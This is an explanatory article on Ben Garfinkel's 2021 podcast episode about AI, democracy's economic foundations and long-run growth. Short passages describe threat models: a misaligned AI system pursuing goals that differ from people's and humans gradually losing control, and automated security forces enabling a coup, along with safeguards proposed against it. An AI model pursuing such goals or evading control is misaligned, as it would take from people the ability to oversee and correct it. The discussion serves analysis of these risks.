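# Ben Garfinkel on the Towards Data Science podcast: superhuman AI, democracy and doubts about AI risk arguments

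## What is this episode, and what does it cover?

Ben Garfinkel researches the long-term risks of new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI). In February 2021 he spoke for a little over an hour on the podcast of Towards Data Science, an online publication about data science and machine learning. He discussed what might happen to politics, the economy and human safety if machines came to do most of what people can do. Garfinkel argued that modern democracy may rest on economic conditions that AI could remove. He also doubted the best-known arguments that an AI system might suddenly turn on humanity, though he did not dismiss them entirely. *Superhuman AI and the Future of Democracy and Government* (Harris, 2021), published by the podcast's host, contains a transcript of the whole conversation, chapter timings and some of the host's take-homes. The transcript is rough and has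 errors such as "Androform" for "land reform".

### The series and the two speakers

The interview was episode 71 of the podcast. It came out on 17 February 2021 and runs for 68 minutes and 58 seconds, according to the listing in Towards Data Science's *Superhuman AI and the future of democracy and government* (2021). It belongs to a run of episodes that Jeremie Harris began in October 2020 with his brother Edouard as guest. In Towards Data Science's *Emerging problems in machine learning* (2020), Harris announced that the show would spend the year on the risks of advanced AI and on how to build systems that fit human values. He interviewed the policy researcher Helen Toner six weeks before Garfinkel's episode, in *The strategic and security implications of AI* (2021). David Roodman, whose model of economic growth Garfinkel mentions on air, was the guest two weeks after it, in *Economic history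 and the road to the singularity* (2021).

Several earlier guests had taken the danger of an AI catastrophe seriously, and Harris invited Garfinkel partly because Garfinkel disagreed with many of their arguments. So for much of the second half, Harris presents other people's arguments to Garfinkel, who doubts them.

Harris trained as a physicist. He completed most of a doctorate on the foundations of quantum mechanics and in 2016 founded a startup that became SharpestMinds, a mentorship programme for people seeking work in machine learning, according to a biography from the publisher Hachette. He ended the podcast in October 2022 with episode 131, *TDS Podcast Finale* (2022), and moved to a new show named after Gladstone AI, an AI safety company he had co-founded. His later work took the more alarmed side of the argument about AI risk. The US State Department commissioned a report on the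 subject from Gladstone AI in November 2022. In the report, released in 2024, the company warned that the most advanced systems could, in a worst case, threaten human extinction, CNN reported. An official stressed that the report did not represent the government's views.

Garfinkel studied physics, mathematics and philosophy at Yale and considered graduate school in the philosophy of physics, which, he told Harris, "fortunately I did not do". Through philosophy he became interested in population ethics, the study of how to weigh the interests of people who do not exist yet, and then in longtermism, the view that effects on future generations should weigh heavily in what we do now. In his last year, Allan Dafoe, a Yale professor who was turning to the politics of AI, advertised for research assistants. Garfinkel had started reading *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick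 Bostrom that made AI risk widely known, and took the job. By 2021 he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Bostrom was its director, and Garfinkel criticises the arguments in *Superintelligence* on the podcast.

Dafoe's group, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), traces its origins to research groups at Yale in 2016 and Oxford in 2017. It took its present name in 2018 as part of the Future of Humanity Institute, and was still there when Harris published the interview. Later that year Dafoe took a senior post at the AI company DeepMind. When GovAI announced that it would become an independent non-profit, it explained that Oxford would not let him hold both positions and that the centre's status at the university depended on his appointment. EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* dates the separation to June 2021, and GovAI's own calendar dates the public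 relaunch to 29 October, with Garfinkel as acting director. He is now executive director. According to GovAI's *Ben Garfinkel*, he went on to study for an Oxford doctorate in international relations, with a thesis on whether economic growth makes the world more secure. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he wrote that AI's transformation of the world "has begun", though it was a speculative premise when the group started.

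### How the hour divides

The title promises democracy and government. Democracy gets four minutes.

| Time | Subject | Minutes (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 0:00–3:14 | Introduction; Garfinkel's background | 3 |
| 3:14–5:23 | Long-term risks from AI, first two kinds | 2 |
| 5:23–9:24 | Why democracy might not last | 4 |
| 9:24–15:12 | What anyone can predict; money, markets, labour and capital | 6 |
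| 15:12–30:36 | Measuring the economy; the history of growth | 15 |
| 30:36–53:54 | Misaligned AI; sudden jumps in ability; self-improving machines | 23 |
| 53:54–1:07:38 | How opinion among safety researchers changed; GPT-3; consciousness | 14 |
| 1:07:38–1:08:58 | Goodbyes | 1 |

The conversation drifts from one subject to the next. Garfinkel's remarks on workers' bargaining power prompt Harris to ask what money would mean once machines do all the work. They then discuss how to measure such a change, which brings them to gross domestic product, the total value of what an economy produces for final sale. Next they discuss whether growth has sped up smoothly over the centuries or in jumps. Harris extends the question back to the origin of life and then, at about half past the hour, applies it to AI, asking whether the change to a world run largely by machines would take decades or happen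 suddenly. Most of the later discussion of AI risk depends on the answer.

The only AI system the two men discuss at any length is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. It was trained to guess the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly web pages. After each guess, small adjustments raised the probability the model gave to the actual next word. Garfinkel points out that people can do a lot with this narrow skill. For example, if they give the model a Spanish sentence followed by a phrase announcing the English translation, the most likely continuation is the translation.

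The episode is only an hour long, and on each subject Garfinkel condensed ideas he had worked out elsewhere. The four minutes on democracy match the argument of his essay *Is Democracy a Fad?*, and the part on growth draws on his 2020 paper about economic history. His doubts about AI risk go back to a 2018 talk, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, and a long 80,000 Hours interview from July 2020, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*.

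### Three kinds of long-term risk

Harris's first substantive question was which existential risk from AI worried people like Garfinkel and Dafoe. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Garfinkel replied that no single risk predominates, and he sorted the worries into three broad groups.

One risk is conflict and instability. Autonomous weapons might make wars between states more likely, or set off fighting by accident before anyone could stop it. AI might also undermine second-strike capability, a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack with one of its own. That ability does much to deter nuclear attacks, so weakening it makes nuclear war more likely. Rivalry between great powers is also part of this risk. In all these cases, the lasting harm would come from a war that AI had made more likely.

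The next group of risks need not involve war or collapse. Garfinkel thinks the way AI reshapes society may not be fixed in advance, so early decisions could determine for generations who holds power, how common democracy is, or which values prevail, including bad ones. Democracy came up in the conversation as an example of this. It would fit the first group equally well, since he counted instability within countries as well as between them. One event could fall under two groups.

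Misalignment, a difference between what an AI system acts to bring about and what people want from it, first came up about 33 minutes in. Garfinkel started with a mundane example, a system that predicts reoffending for a court and is, in a sense, trying to make its predictions more accurate. Many future systems will probably also behave as though they had objectives, and the fear is that they will be very good at achieving objectives that differ from ours. At the mild end of the range he described, people hand over more and more to many systems whose goals are slightly off, and gradually lose control of the future. At the extreme end, a single system far more capable than anything before it appears abruptly and wreaks havoc by itself. He had thought mostly about the extreme version, partly because he encountered it first and partly because it is the one outsiders have heard of.

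Garfinkel's objections apply only to the extreme end of the third group. The argument about democracy does not depend on AI being misaligned, since an autocrat would want police robots that obey their owner perfectly. In a later talk, *Catastrophic Risks from Unsafe AI* (May 2023), he named misalignment as one of two key threats, along with the emergence of dangerous capabilities, and urged his audience to concentrate on cases where careful action could make the difference.

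### What someone in 1500 could have known about the internet

Garfinkel thought people could say very little in detail about a world with AI far beyond today's, but perhaps something in outline. He asked Harris to picture a person in the year 1500 who hears an abstract description of the internet, which says that messages will travel much faster and information will be much quicker to find. That person could correctly conclude that agents overseas would have less freedom to act on their own, because their superiors could reach them. They could also conclude that businesses could grow larger, because coordinating many people would be easier, and that some people might work far from their employer. But nobody in 1500 would predict Reddit, or the surge in the shares of the retailer GameStop that users of a Reddit forum had helped to drive a few weeks before the episode. A person who tried to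 fill in the details without having seen a computer would get them "completely, completely wrong".

This gave Garfinkel a limited confidence in economic theory. Economists divide the inputs to production into labour (the work people do) and capital (the machines, buildings and software they use). With a model of those two quantities, they can work out what follows if capital becomes able to replace labour, without specifying what the machines look like. He expected such reasoning to hold "at least a little bit", and much else that people say today to look silly later.

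The analogy is helpful, but it makes forecasting look somewhat easier than it is, because Garfinkel chose the successful inferences knowing how things turned out. For example, cheap communication makes a large firm easier to run, but it also makes it easier to buy from outsiders what a firm used to do for itself, which would keep firms small. Someone in 1500 had no way to tell which effect would be stronger. So an abstract model can identify the forces at work without showing how they balance out, which limits any forecast about democracy or wages.

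It also affects Garfinkel's two kinds of argument about democracy differently. He called one an outside view, which is a prediction based on how similar cases turned out. Governments that answer to nearly all adults are rare in history, so a great upheaval might well end them. This argument requires almost no knowledge of what the upheaval will be like. The other was an inside view, a prediction based on the causes at work in this particular case, here the falling value of human labour. The inside view is more informative, but it works only if "labour" still means something definite when the upheaval happens.

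Harris doubted that it would. He said a price is what individual humans are willing to pay for something, so the idea of a market assumes human participants. He asked at what point an AI system would count as a participant, with needs that move prices, if machines did all the work and much of the buying and selling. He also asked what it would mean to redistribute wealth. He raised the same difficulty in his written introduction, where he said AI systems would count as capital while doing most of our labour. He admitted that his objection was not constructive, because it rejected a tool without offering a replacement.

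Garfinkel agreed with about half of this. He said the line between people and their tools is currently very firm, though the corporation, which resembles a person for certain purposes, blurs it a little. He saw no ambiguity between labour and capital. Broadly capable AI systems that act for people and pursue their values could make both lines much less clear, and any reasoning that relies on sharp distinctions might then fail in ways nobody can foresee now. But he did not give up the models, and the argument he had just made about democracy depends on them.

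Garfinkel's own organisation has since done practical work on part of Harris's question. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, now make phone calls and buy goods online. In a January 2025 paper that the GovAI report highlights, Alan Chan and colleagues argue that existing tools do little to govern how such agents deal with legal and economic institutions. For instance, if a user tells an agent to do something illegal, the other party to the deal has no assurance that any human will be held responsible. The paper proposes, among other things, protocols that tie each agent to an identifiable user, perhaps by building on the systems people already use to log in to websites. The agent would then remain a tool, with its user as the buyer, and prices would still depend on what people want as long as agents spent their users' money on their users' instructions. The protocols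 would not cover Harris's harder case, a machine that buys for its own purposes, because there would be no user to identify.

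## Why might democracy decline once machines do most of the work?

On the podcast, Garfinkel only sketched his case for doubting that democracy will last. His full version, *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), appeared on a blog nine days after the episode. It adds a theory of why rulers gave up power, a numerical forecast and, in the comments, his replies to critics.

### Two centuries out of five thousand years

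Garfinkel calls a state a proper democracy only if elections decide, at least indirectly, who holds the most important offices, a large share of the population can vote, and officials count the votes more or less accurately and equally. Weaker democratic elements were not that uncommon in older states, and on the podcast he gave the Roman Senate as an example. These elements tended to fade as states expanded or came under the influence of larger ones. A few small Greek states came close to proper democracy for a couple of hundred years, but dictatorship was otherwise the norm from the first states, about five thousand years ago, until the last two centuries.

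Democracy has been widespread for less than two centuries. According to *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023), only a few American states and several Swiss cantons let all men vote in reasonably competitive elections before 1848. After the First World War, 28 countries did, or 42% of all sovereign states. The number had fallen to 13 by 1940, but democracy later recovered, and the share of democracies levelled off at around 60% in the early 2000s.

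Garfinkel compares democracy with other social trends that once looked strong. Europeans took up witch-hunting in earnest around 1500, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost stopped by the early eighteenth century. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years, until nearly all of them became Christian. Christianity, Islam and the state have all survived. Garfinkel concludes from these mixed outcomes that two hundred years of growth is normally very weak evidence about whether a trend will last.

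Garfinkel considered the reply that economies and technologies change much faster now than they did in ancient Greece, so democracy's survival through two modern centuries may be stronger evidence of durability than two ancient centuries would be. But the coming centuries may bring change at least as fast, which gives existing trends more chances to end. He thought the two considerations might cancel out.

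### Why rulers gave up power

To explain why democracy might decline, Garfinkel turned to the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) later awarded them and Simon Johnson the economics prize for research on how political institutions shape the wealth of nations. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their book on dictatorship and democracy, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) divide society into a small elite and a much larger body of citizens, then ask why an elite would ever let the citizens vote.

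Citizens without votes sometimes gain power over the elite for a short time. A harvest fails or a war goes badly, crowds fill the capital, and the elite cannot rely on the army. If the elite promises the crowd money in future years, the promise has almost no credibility, because both sides know the elite will have little reason to keep paying once the crowd has gone home. Extending the vote makes the promise credible, because the people who benefit then make the decision. It would seem more expensive for the elite than buying the crowd off, since poorer people can then tax it year after year. Earl Grey, presenting electoral reform to the British Parliament in 1831, said its principle was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

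The elite can also use force, but force kills people and destroys property, and it may bring foreign sanctions or fail. So when the threat of revolt is real, the elite compares what it would lose under democracy with what it would lose through repression. To use invented numbers, if it expects to lose 30 a year to taxes under democracy and 50 a year by ruling by force, it will grant the vote. If it would lose only 5 by using force, it will keep power, however angry people are.

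Industrialisation changed both sides of this comparison. Before it, elite wealth was mostly land, which governments can easily tax or divide among farmers and owners cannot take abroad. Landowners therefore had good reason to fear voters, and demands for land reform were central to popular movements in farming societies. A car factory is harder to split up without losing output, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also benefit from some policies voters want, such as tax-funded primary schools, which give them workers who can read.

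Refusing democracy also became riskier for rulers. Workers who produced more could do more damage by striking. People packed into cities could organise more easily and threaten the centres of power. States that relied on mass armies had to arm commoners, who could resist conscription until they got political concessions. And unlike trouble on a single estate, a stoppage in one factory could spread along a supply chain.

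The value of labour rose later than Garfinkel said on air, where he placed the rise around the industrial revolution. Boix shows that early factories mostly employed cheap, unskilled workers. Labour's share of British national income fell from around 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845, and British men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. Full democracy was still not feasible. Wages did not rise across the board until electricity and the assembly line created demand for semi-skilled workers, who could read a machine's instructions and repair it. In the American car industry, the average annual wage rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 by 1924.

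This supports Garfinkel's general case because it ties democracy more closely to how useful ordinary workers are to the owners of machines. It also suggests that democracy could start to decline long before machines do everything. Boix argues that information technology already favours the highly skilled and makes routine semi-skilled work redundant, which has widened income gaps and strained political consensus in rich democracies.

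### What full automation would undo

Under full automation, machines can do every economically useful task more cheaply than people. Garfinkel expects something like this to become possible eventually, and human labour to lose nearly all its value when it does.

Employers would then lose nothing from a strike. An army of machines would not need conscripts, so people could not bargain by refusing to serve. If machines could also police and put down protests more effectively than people, rulers would no longer fear crowds in the capital. In Acemoglu and Robinson's terms, the cost of repression would fall sharply.

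Democracy would meanwhile cost the elite more. People would live on investments or welfare payments, and Garfinkel thinks a huge lower class might depend on welfare. That class might demand drastic redistribution, since the gap would be wide, nobody could say the rich had earned their income by working, and taking their wealth would disrupt production less than it would today. Educating the population would no longer make the owners of machines richer. On the podcast, he compared this world to the one before industrialization, when wealth was largely something people owned and collected rent on.

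Acemoglu and Robinson expect democracy to emerge most easily at moderate levels of inequality. They argue that citizens have little reason to revolt in very equal societies, such as Singapore. Citizens have strong reason to revolt in very unequal societies, such as South Africa before 1994, but the elite has so much to lose that it prefers force. Full automation as Garfinkel describes it would combine extreme inequality with easy repression, the combination that Acemoglu and Robinson think kept apartheid in place.

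His comparison with land is weaker where owners of machines can threaten to invest elsewhere. Landowners feared voters partly because land cannot move. The owner of a data centre cannot easily move the building either, but can threaten to build the next one in another country, as a car manufacturer can. As long as that threat works, it limits how heavily voters can tax machines, and so how much the owners have to fear from elections. The comparison would be much closer if a few sites with abundant power and land became impossible to replace.

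Garfinkel listed two ways automation might help democracy. If output grows enormously, elites might resist redistribution less, because a rich person who gives up half of a vast fortune hardly notices. Machines that enforce the law and count votes correctly could also protect democratic institutions from later meddling, though he added that they could protect a dictatorship just as well.

### The odds Garfinkel gave

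In the essay's last footnote, Garfinkel put the chance at about four in five that, in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live under proper democracy than in 2021, when the share was somewhere between 10% and 50% depending on how strictly one defines democracy. The estimate assumes that individual people still more or less exist by then, that there are at least a million of them, and that they still largely govern themselves. People who cite the figure usually leave out these conditions. Garfinkel later lowered the estimate to 65%, partly because of the comments, and called it "mostly made-up".

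Garfinkel's forecast rests mainly on how rare democracy has been, and less on automation than one would guess from the essay. If democracy spread largely as a cultural wave, he expects the wave to recede some time in the next thousand years, regardless of automation. If economic change caused the spread, he thinks the best one can assume is roughly even odds that future economic changes will help or harm democracy.

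Garfinkel was more hopeful about the near term. In a reply to a reader, he guessed there was about a 70% chance that the average country would score higher on a standard index of democracy in 2050 than in 2021. He also didn't think a less democratic future had to be a dystopia. He expected democracies to keep treating their people better than dictatorships do, but pointed out that most people already lived under dictatorial governments and that daily life for most of them was not a catastrophe.

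### Objections, and Garfinkel's replies

Several readers objected to the essay's choice of comparison. One cited the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who holds that before about twelve thousand years ago people lived in small bands without rulers and made group decisions together. Autocracy is the exception in human history if those bands are counted, and democracy also looks fairly normal if only industrialised states are counted. In a footnote, Garfinkel had already accepted that hunter-gatherers tend to be egalitarian, but pointed out that farming then made states possible, and with them hierarchy and slavery. The longer record therefore weakens his argument that democracy is historically rare, but it supports his argument about causes, because the new way of producing food made people less free. The early evidence is disputed, however. Another reader cited a review of 34 world regions,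 which found that many peoples without farming were settled and unequal.

A different reader noticed that the essay never counts how many two-century trends reversed, so "often" could mean one in twenty. Garfinkel agreed that somebody should build a database of such trends. He suggested starting with a well-documented period such as the late Roman Empire, when Christianity and the worship of Sol Invictus, the sun god, both rose but only Christianity lasted. He warned that historians may have missed many short-lived trends, especially in older periods. If so, a count from surviving records would make trends look more durable than they are. Without such a count, the outside view supports doubt about democracy's future much better than it supports a particular percentage.

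Economists' standard reason to doubt that human labour will lose its value is that two centuries of automation have raised wages. Garfinkel accepted this history and explained it by imagining an economy that makes only cheese sandwiches. If machines take over cheese-making, cheese gets cheaper, people want more sandwiches, and bakeries hire more workers. But if machines also take over bread-making, the displaced workers have no other jobs to move to. A factory with ten thousand dollars to spare will then buy another machine, because it adds more output than a person on a living wage would.

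The reader he was answering had also doubted that companies would have a financial reason to build general-purpose AI instead of narrow systems, and thought mass unemployment less likely without it. Garfinkel replied that a large collection of narrow systems would be enough if together they covered every task, and he saw no fundamental barrier to this because the brain is a physical object. He made an exception for work that customers want a human to do, such as playing sport, giving therapy or preaching. But he doubted that this would keep most people employed, and a country where people did only those jobs would still have automated its army and police. He was less sure what to make of comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything. Under that principle people would still have something to sell, but the price might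 not cover their food and rent. The reader was not fully persuaded, and answered that some tasks do need general intelligence and that hiring people for those would stay cheaper than using machines, at least up to a point, partly because developing and maintaining AI systems takes human work.

The strongest case for optimism is that institutions can outlive the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson rely on this, because a vote the elite could easily take back would be no better than a promise. They say that once democracy exists, people build parties and trade unions around it and will fight to keep them, and the majority gains more control over the army. One reader with a background in the subject told Garfinkel that established democracies have proved fairly resilient. Garfinkel doubted that habit alone could preserve democracy for centuries after its original causes had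 gone. He expected the conditions that help democracy emerge to overlap heavily with those that help it survive.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of the research on automation and democracy, cites a finding by Boese and colleagues that only about a fifth of democracies avoid breakdown once they have begun to slide towards autocracy. Economic development makes the slide less likely to start but gives no protection after that. Full automation would also weaken the supports for democracy that Acemoglu and Robinson name. A trade union whose members have no work cannot strike, and a majority keeps its hold on an automated army only if it controls the machines.

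Some scholars doubt that rulers calculated so carefully. Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake* raises the possibility that autocrats often brought about democracy by accident. If so, changes in the value of labour matter less than Garfinkel supposed. AI could still matter, because a ruler with better information and advice might make fewer such mistakes.

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels offer a rival theory, which Garfinkel mentions in a footnote. They argue that newly rich people without political power supported democracy because they feared rulers who could seize their property more than they feared poor voters. Owners of machines might have the same fear, and so want limits on government even when nobody else works. But a parliament of owners could impose those limits without giving everyone a vote.

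### Armies, rival states and coups

Garfinkel focused mostly on bargaining within one country, where the rich concede power because the poor can hurt them. Later writers have described other ways automation could weaken democracy.

Von Knebel gives more weight to foreign enemies than to revolt. Rulers who needed huge armies offered political rights to the men they conscripted, and most European laws granting universal suffrage came around major wars. Democracies then competed well with other states. They tended to win their wars and, by one estimate, democratisation raised income per person by about 20%. They also handled information better than centralised states such as the Soviet Union, whose planners could not keep track of a whole economy. AI could remove each advantage by replacing conscripts, automating research and letting a central government process far more information than Soviet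 planners could. On this account, democracy could decline even where no elite tried to abolish it, because democracies would no longer outperform their rivals.

The review also concludes that fear of revolt probably did not drive the rise of democracy, which would remove one of the main supports for Garfinkel's argument. The evidence is thin. It is mostly that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic, and private guns are a poor measure of the threat from strikes and crowds. Von Knebel also focused on transitions that regime leaders began or assisted, and set revolutions aside. But Acemoglu and Robinson's theory is about what such leaders did to avoid a revolution.

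*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument from competition. Co-author David Duvenaud, a Toronto computer scientist, defended it in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded that August. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said, and he expects people to stop being needed. Garfinkel imagined elites who keep control of the machines and stop sharing power, but Duvenaud thinks the elites could lose control too, even if every AI system obeys its owner. He cites as a precedent the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth that industry created.

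Garfinkel expected governments to ignore protest because machines could suppress it cheaply, but Duvenaud expects protest to grow, since perhaps 30% or 40% of people would have unlimited free time and AI systems to help them organise. He thinks a government that allowed them today's freedoms would collapse, so any party in office would have to restrict those freedoms. People would also compete for a fixed pool of public payments, and each would lose when someone else argued well for a larger share.

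Wiblin asked why people would not grow rich if they owned all the machines. Duvenaud admitted that he had no conclusive answer, and that respect for property might well survive. His argument depends on free countries falling behind unfree ones, which is harder to show under full automation. If citizens produce nothing in either kind of country, the free one's only disadvantage is what it spends on its people and loses to disorder. Both could be a small share of an economy hundreds of times larger than today's. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period, and thinks the real danger will come later, when growth has made land or energy scarce again and people must compete with machines for it.

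A coup could come much sooner. In *Carl Shulman on government and society after AGI*, another of Wiblin's interviews, the researcher Carl Shulman points out that a coup needs the cooperation of many people, including soldiers, who may refuse to obey. If machines replace those soldiers and all follow one general, nobody is left to refuse. The research organisation Forethought published a report on AI-enabled coups in 2025.

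This danger requires only that a government automate its security forces, regardless of what happens to wages. A government could do that while most people still have jobs and can still strike. The danger also depends on which safeguards are in place, which a working democracy can decide in advance. Shulman proposes building the equivalent of civilian control into the machines, so that they refuse to take part in a coup. Outsiders would check that the machines really would refuse, and no single party could change the rules. Garfinkel's point about locking in institutions applies especially here, because whoever sets those rules when the army is automated may keep power for a very long time.

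### Is demand for human work falling yet?

According to studies and news reports from 2019 to 2023 that von Knebel collects, a shortage of skilled people was holding back AI development, and Chinese firms were recruiting engineers from Taiwan and South Korea. Work was therefore still far from fully automated, since full automation would leave companies no reason to recruit engineers from abroad. But the shortage concerned a small number of specialists, and AI has since advanced in technical work such as chip design. A country can compete hard for a few thousand engineers without needing an educated population, so demand for these specialists could stay high long after most workers had lost their bargaining power.

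## Would AI make economic growth speed up sharply?

If machines could do nearly all useful work, people would lose bargaining power, but the economy might grow much faster than it ever has. Garfinkel and Harris discussed whether such a speed-up is likely, given history, starting with how to measure it.

### What GDP can and cannot measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only final sales, because the price of a ceiling fan already includes the cost of its screws. This total rises with prices even if output doesn't. Real GDP corrects for that by valuing today's output at the prices of a past year. Garfinkel explained the correction to Harris using the example of an economy that sells only butter. If inflation raises the price of butter a thousandfold while the amount sold doubles, uncorrected GDP rises two-thousandfold, but real GDP only doubles.

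The correction gets harder over centuries, because most of what people bought in 2020 had no price in 1700. Garfinkel therefore treats real GDP as an imprecise measure that is good enough for large claims. He is confident that output per person was lower in 10,000 BC than it is today, though he could not say exactly how to compare the two. A forecast that automation will multiply the growth rate by ten is also meaningful, even if the GDP of such an economy is a little ambiguous. It would mean much less to forecast that growth will average 2.5% rather than 2% over the next three centuries.

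GDP also misses a lot of what makes life better. Garfinkel's examples were clean air, the invention of anaesthesia, and how much better light bulbs are than candles, an improvement that the economist William Nordhaus showed hardly appears in the figures. Still, people in countries with high GDP per person currently tend to live longer and be more satisfied, so GDP per person would help someone choosing where to live.

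Garfinkel expected this link to weaken under full automation. Growth might then consist mostly of machines building other machines, and he would not be shocked if the economy grew tenfold while a person's life did not improve tenfold. GDP counts new machines as final products, so it can correctly show tenfold growth even if consumption rises much less. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy produces 100 units a year and people consume 80. If output rises tenfold to 1,000 units and 840 of those are new machines, people consume 160, twice as much as before.

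### A few jumps or one long acceleration

Garfinkel described two readings of economic history. In one, the economy barely grew until something changed in Britain and nearby countries between about 1750 and 1850. People left farming for industry, fossil fuels replaced wood, and research began to contribute to growth. In this reading, the economy had switched to a new regime in which it could grow faster, and the adoption of farming after the last ice age may have been an earlier switch.

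In the other reading, growth has been speeding up throughout the history of civilisation, and the industrial revolution was when it became fast enough for people to notice. The economist Michael Kremer set out this view in a 1993 paper. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people, so a larger economy grows faster. David Roodman, an adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, later built a version that allows for random shocks. Without the shocks, its central equation is roughly:

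growth rate = s × y^B

Here y is the size of the economy, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and B determines how strongly growth responds to size. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC. The table shows how different values of B would affect an imaginary economy that starts growing at 2% a year.

| B | Growth rate once the economy has quadrupled | Years from the start until output becomes infinite |
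|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | never |
| 0.55 (Roodman's estimate) | about 4.3% | about 91 |
| 1 | 8% | 50 |

At B = 0, growth is exponential, so every doubling takes the same time. At B = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 25 years, the next two take 12.5 and 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. Economists call this hyperbolic growth. At B = 0.55, each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before, so infinitely many still fit into a finite time.

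No real economy can become infinite, so the infinity in Roodman's result marks the point where his equations stop applying. Towards Data Science introduced his own episode by comparing the result to the equations for a gas, in which some quantities go to infinity at the point where the gas condenses. Roodman's equations might stop applying because a new kind of economy begins, or because growth slows down, as it did for world population. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes a well-known 1960 model in which hyperbolic growth would have made the population infinite by 2026. The population reached 4 billion in 1975, but the United Nations has since projected that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

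### How little the ancient data can settle

On the podcast, Garfinkel presented the two readings evenly. Five months earlier, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he had been much more critical of the long acceleration, reporting "very little empirical support" for the claim that growth had been hyperbolic since the beginning of farming.

His main complaint was that the data were unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Garfinkel also looked at archaeological studies, including some that use radiocarbon dates to track how many people lived in a region. The best-grounded datasets were at least weakly in tension with a steady acceleration, though he saw about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data could not distinguish the two readings.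 When he fitted an equation like Roodman's to standard population figures up to 1700, he got a value of B somewhere between −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes both zero, which means no acceleration, and values that lead to infinity. He gave the result little weight because those figures were so unreliable.

In the first comment under the post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the early figures were too noisy to use. He later showed how much the conclusion depends on the population estimate for AD 1. If the world's population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it by about 13,000. Christiano thought that was far too much, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is wrong and the population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold growth before AD 1, which is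 quite plausible and requires no acceleration.

Christiano, by contrast, thought the bad data should push people back towards whatever they had good reason to believe beforehand, and that continuous acceleration with a lot of noise was the simpler assumption. The main alternative uses three exponential curves, one for foraging, one for farming and one for industry. Its many adjustable numbers should help it fit the record better than a simple model, but it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, because the growth rate kept rising. Christiano suspected that people took the three curves seriously mainly because they had a general sense that the farming and industrial revolutions were abrupt. Garfinkel had rejected that kind of guesswork in the population figures.

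Garfinkel replied that a change of regime could take several centuries, and that growth need not follow neat exponential curves during it. He added that the period after 1500 was unusual because potatoes and maize from the Americas helped the Old World's population to surge. He also thought the three kinds of society grew in different ways. Nomadic foragers could not build up capital such as draft animals, and farming societies had no organised research and little energy beyond what plants and muscles supplied. Christiano answered that a long list of differences makes an abrupt change less likely, unless something made them all change together. Garfinkel thought they had changed at roughly the same time, whatever the reason. He eventually called the two readings at least comparably plausible, which is a less sceptical position than his summary suggests.

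Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when any value above zero is enough for runaway growth. Evidence against B = 1 therefore does little to rule out the outcome named in the post's title. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". Roodman in turn accepted that growth may have come in bursts. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as the world reached in 1820.

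The choice between the two readings matters less for predicting future growth than the long argument over it suggests. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* points to a 2000 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, who treated history as a series of abrupt changes and extended the pattern. He concluded that within a century the world might enter a new regime in which the economy doubles every two weeks or less. Garfinkel's estimate was milder. He thought that if growth has jumped twice, at least one more jump is more likely than not, and that on either view we should "have our seatbelts buckled." But two jumps are a tiny sample, and neither reading shows that AI would cause the next one. That depends on whether AI can speed up the research that produces growth.

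### Machines that improve machines

Harris asked whether someone would eventually build an AI system capable of recursive self-improvement, which means repeatedly making itself better at improving itself. Garfinkel agreed that technology often helps to produce better technology. Chip engineers, for example, would find their jobs much harder without computers. But he said a tool usually improves something other than itself. He expected AI to play a growing part in developing AI, and saw no strong reason for a system to modify itself when it could help train a separate one, which seemed tidier to him.

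Harris replied that it hardly matters which system improves which, because people would be surprised either way if the whole loop ran at machine speed without them. Garfinkel agreed that the important question was whether human labour was still part of the process.

He then pointed out that machines had been taking over research tasks for a century without causing an explosion in growth. Early in the twentieth century, scientists and engineers did a huge amount of calculation by hand, and computers have since removed nearly all of that work. Yet productivity in the leading countries has grown no faster since the middle of the century, and if anything more slowly. The usual explanation is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers make the easy discoveries first. The philosopher Thorstad reports that chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware every two years from 1971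 to 2014, but each unit of research effort became eighteen times less productive, so they had to spend far more on research. Thorstad also reports that American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.

Garfinkel also gave the best reply to his own argument. People have always been part of the research process. If the number of researchers is fixed, giving them more and better machines helps less and less, because the people's pace still limits the work. The number of researchers can't rise quickly either, since it depends on population. If machines did all the research, this limit would disappear, and each improvement could feed directly into the next.

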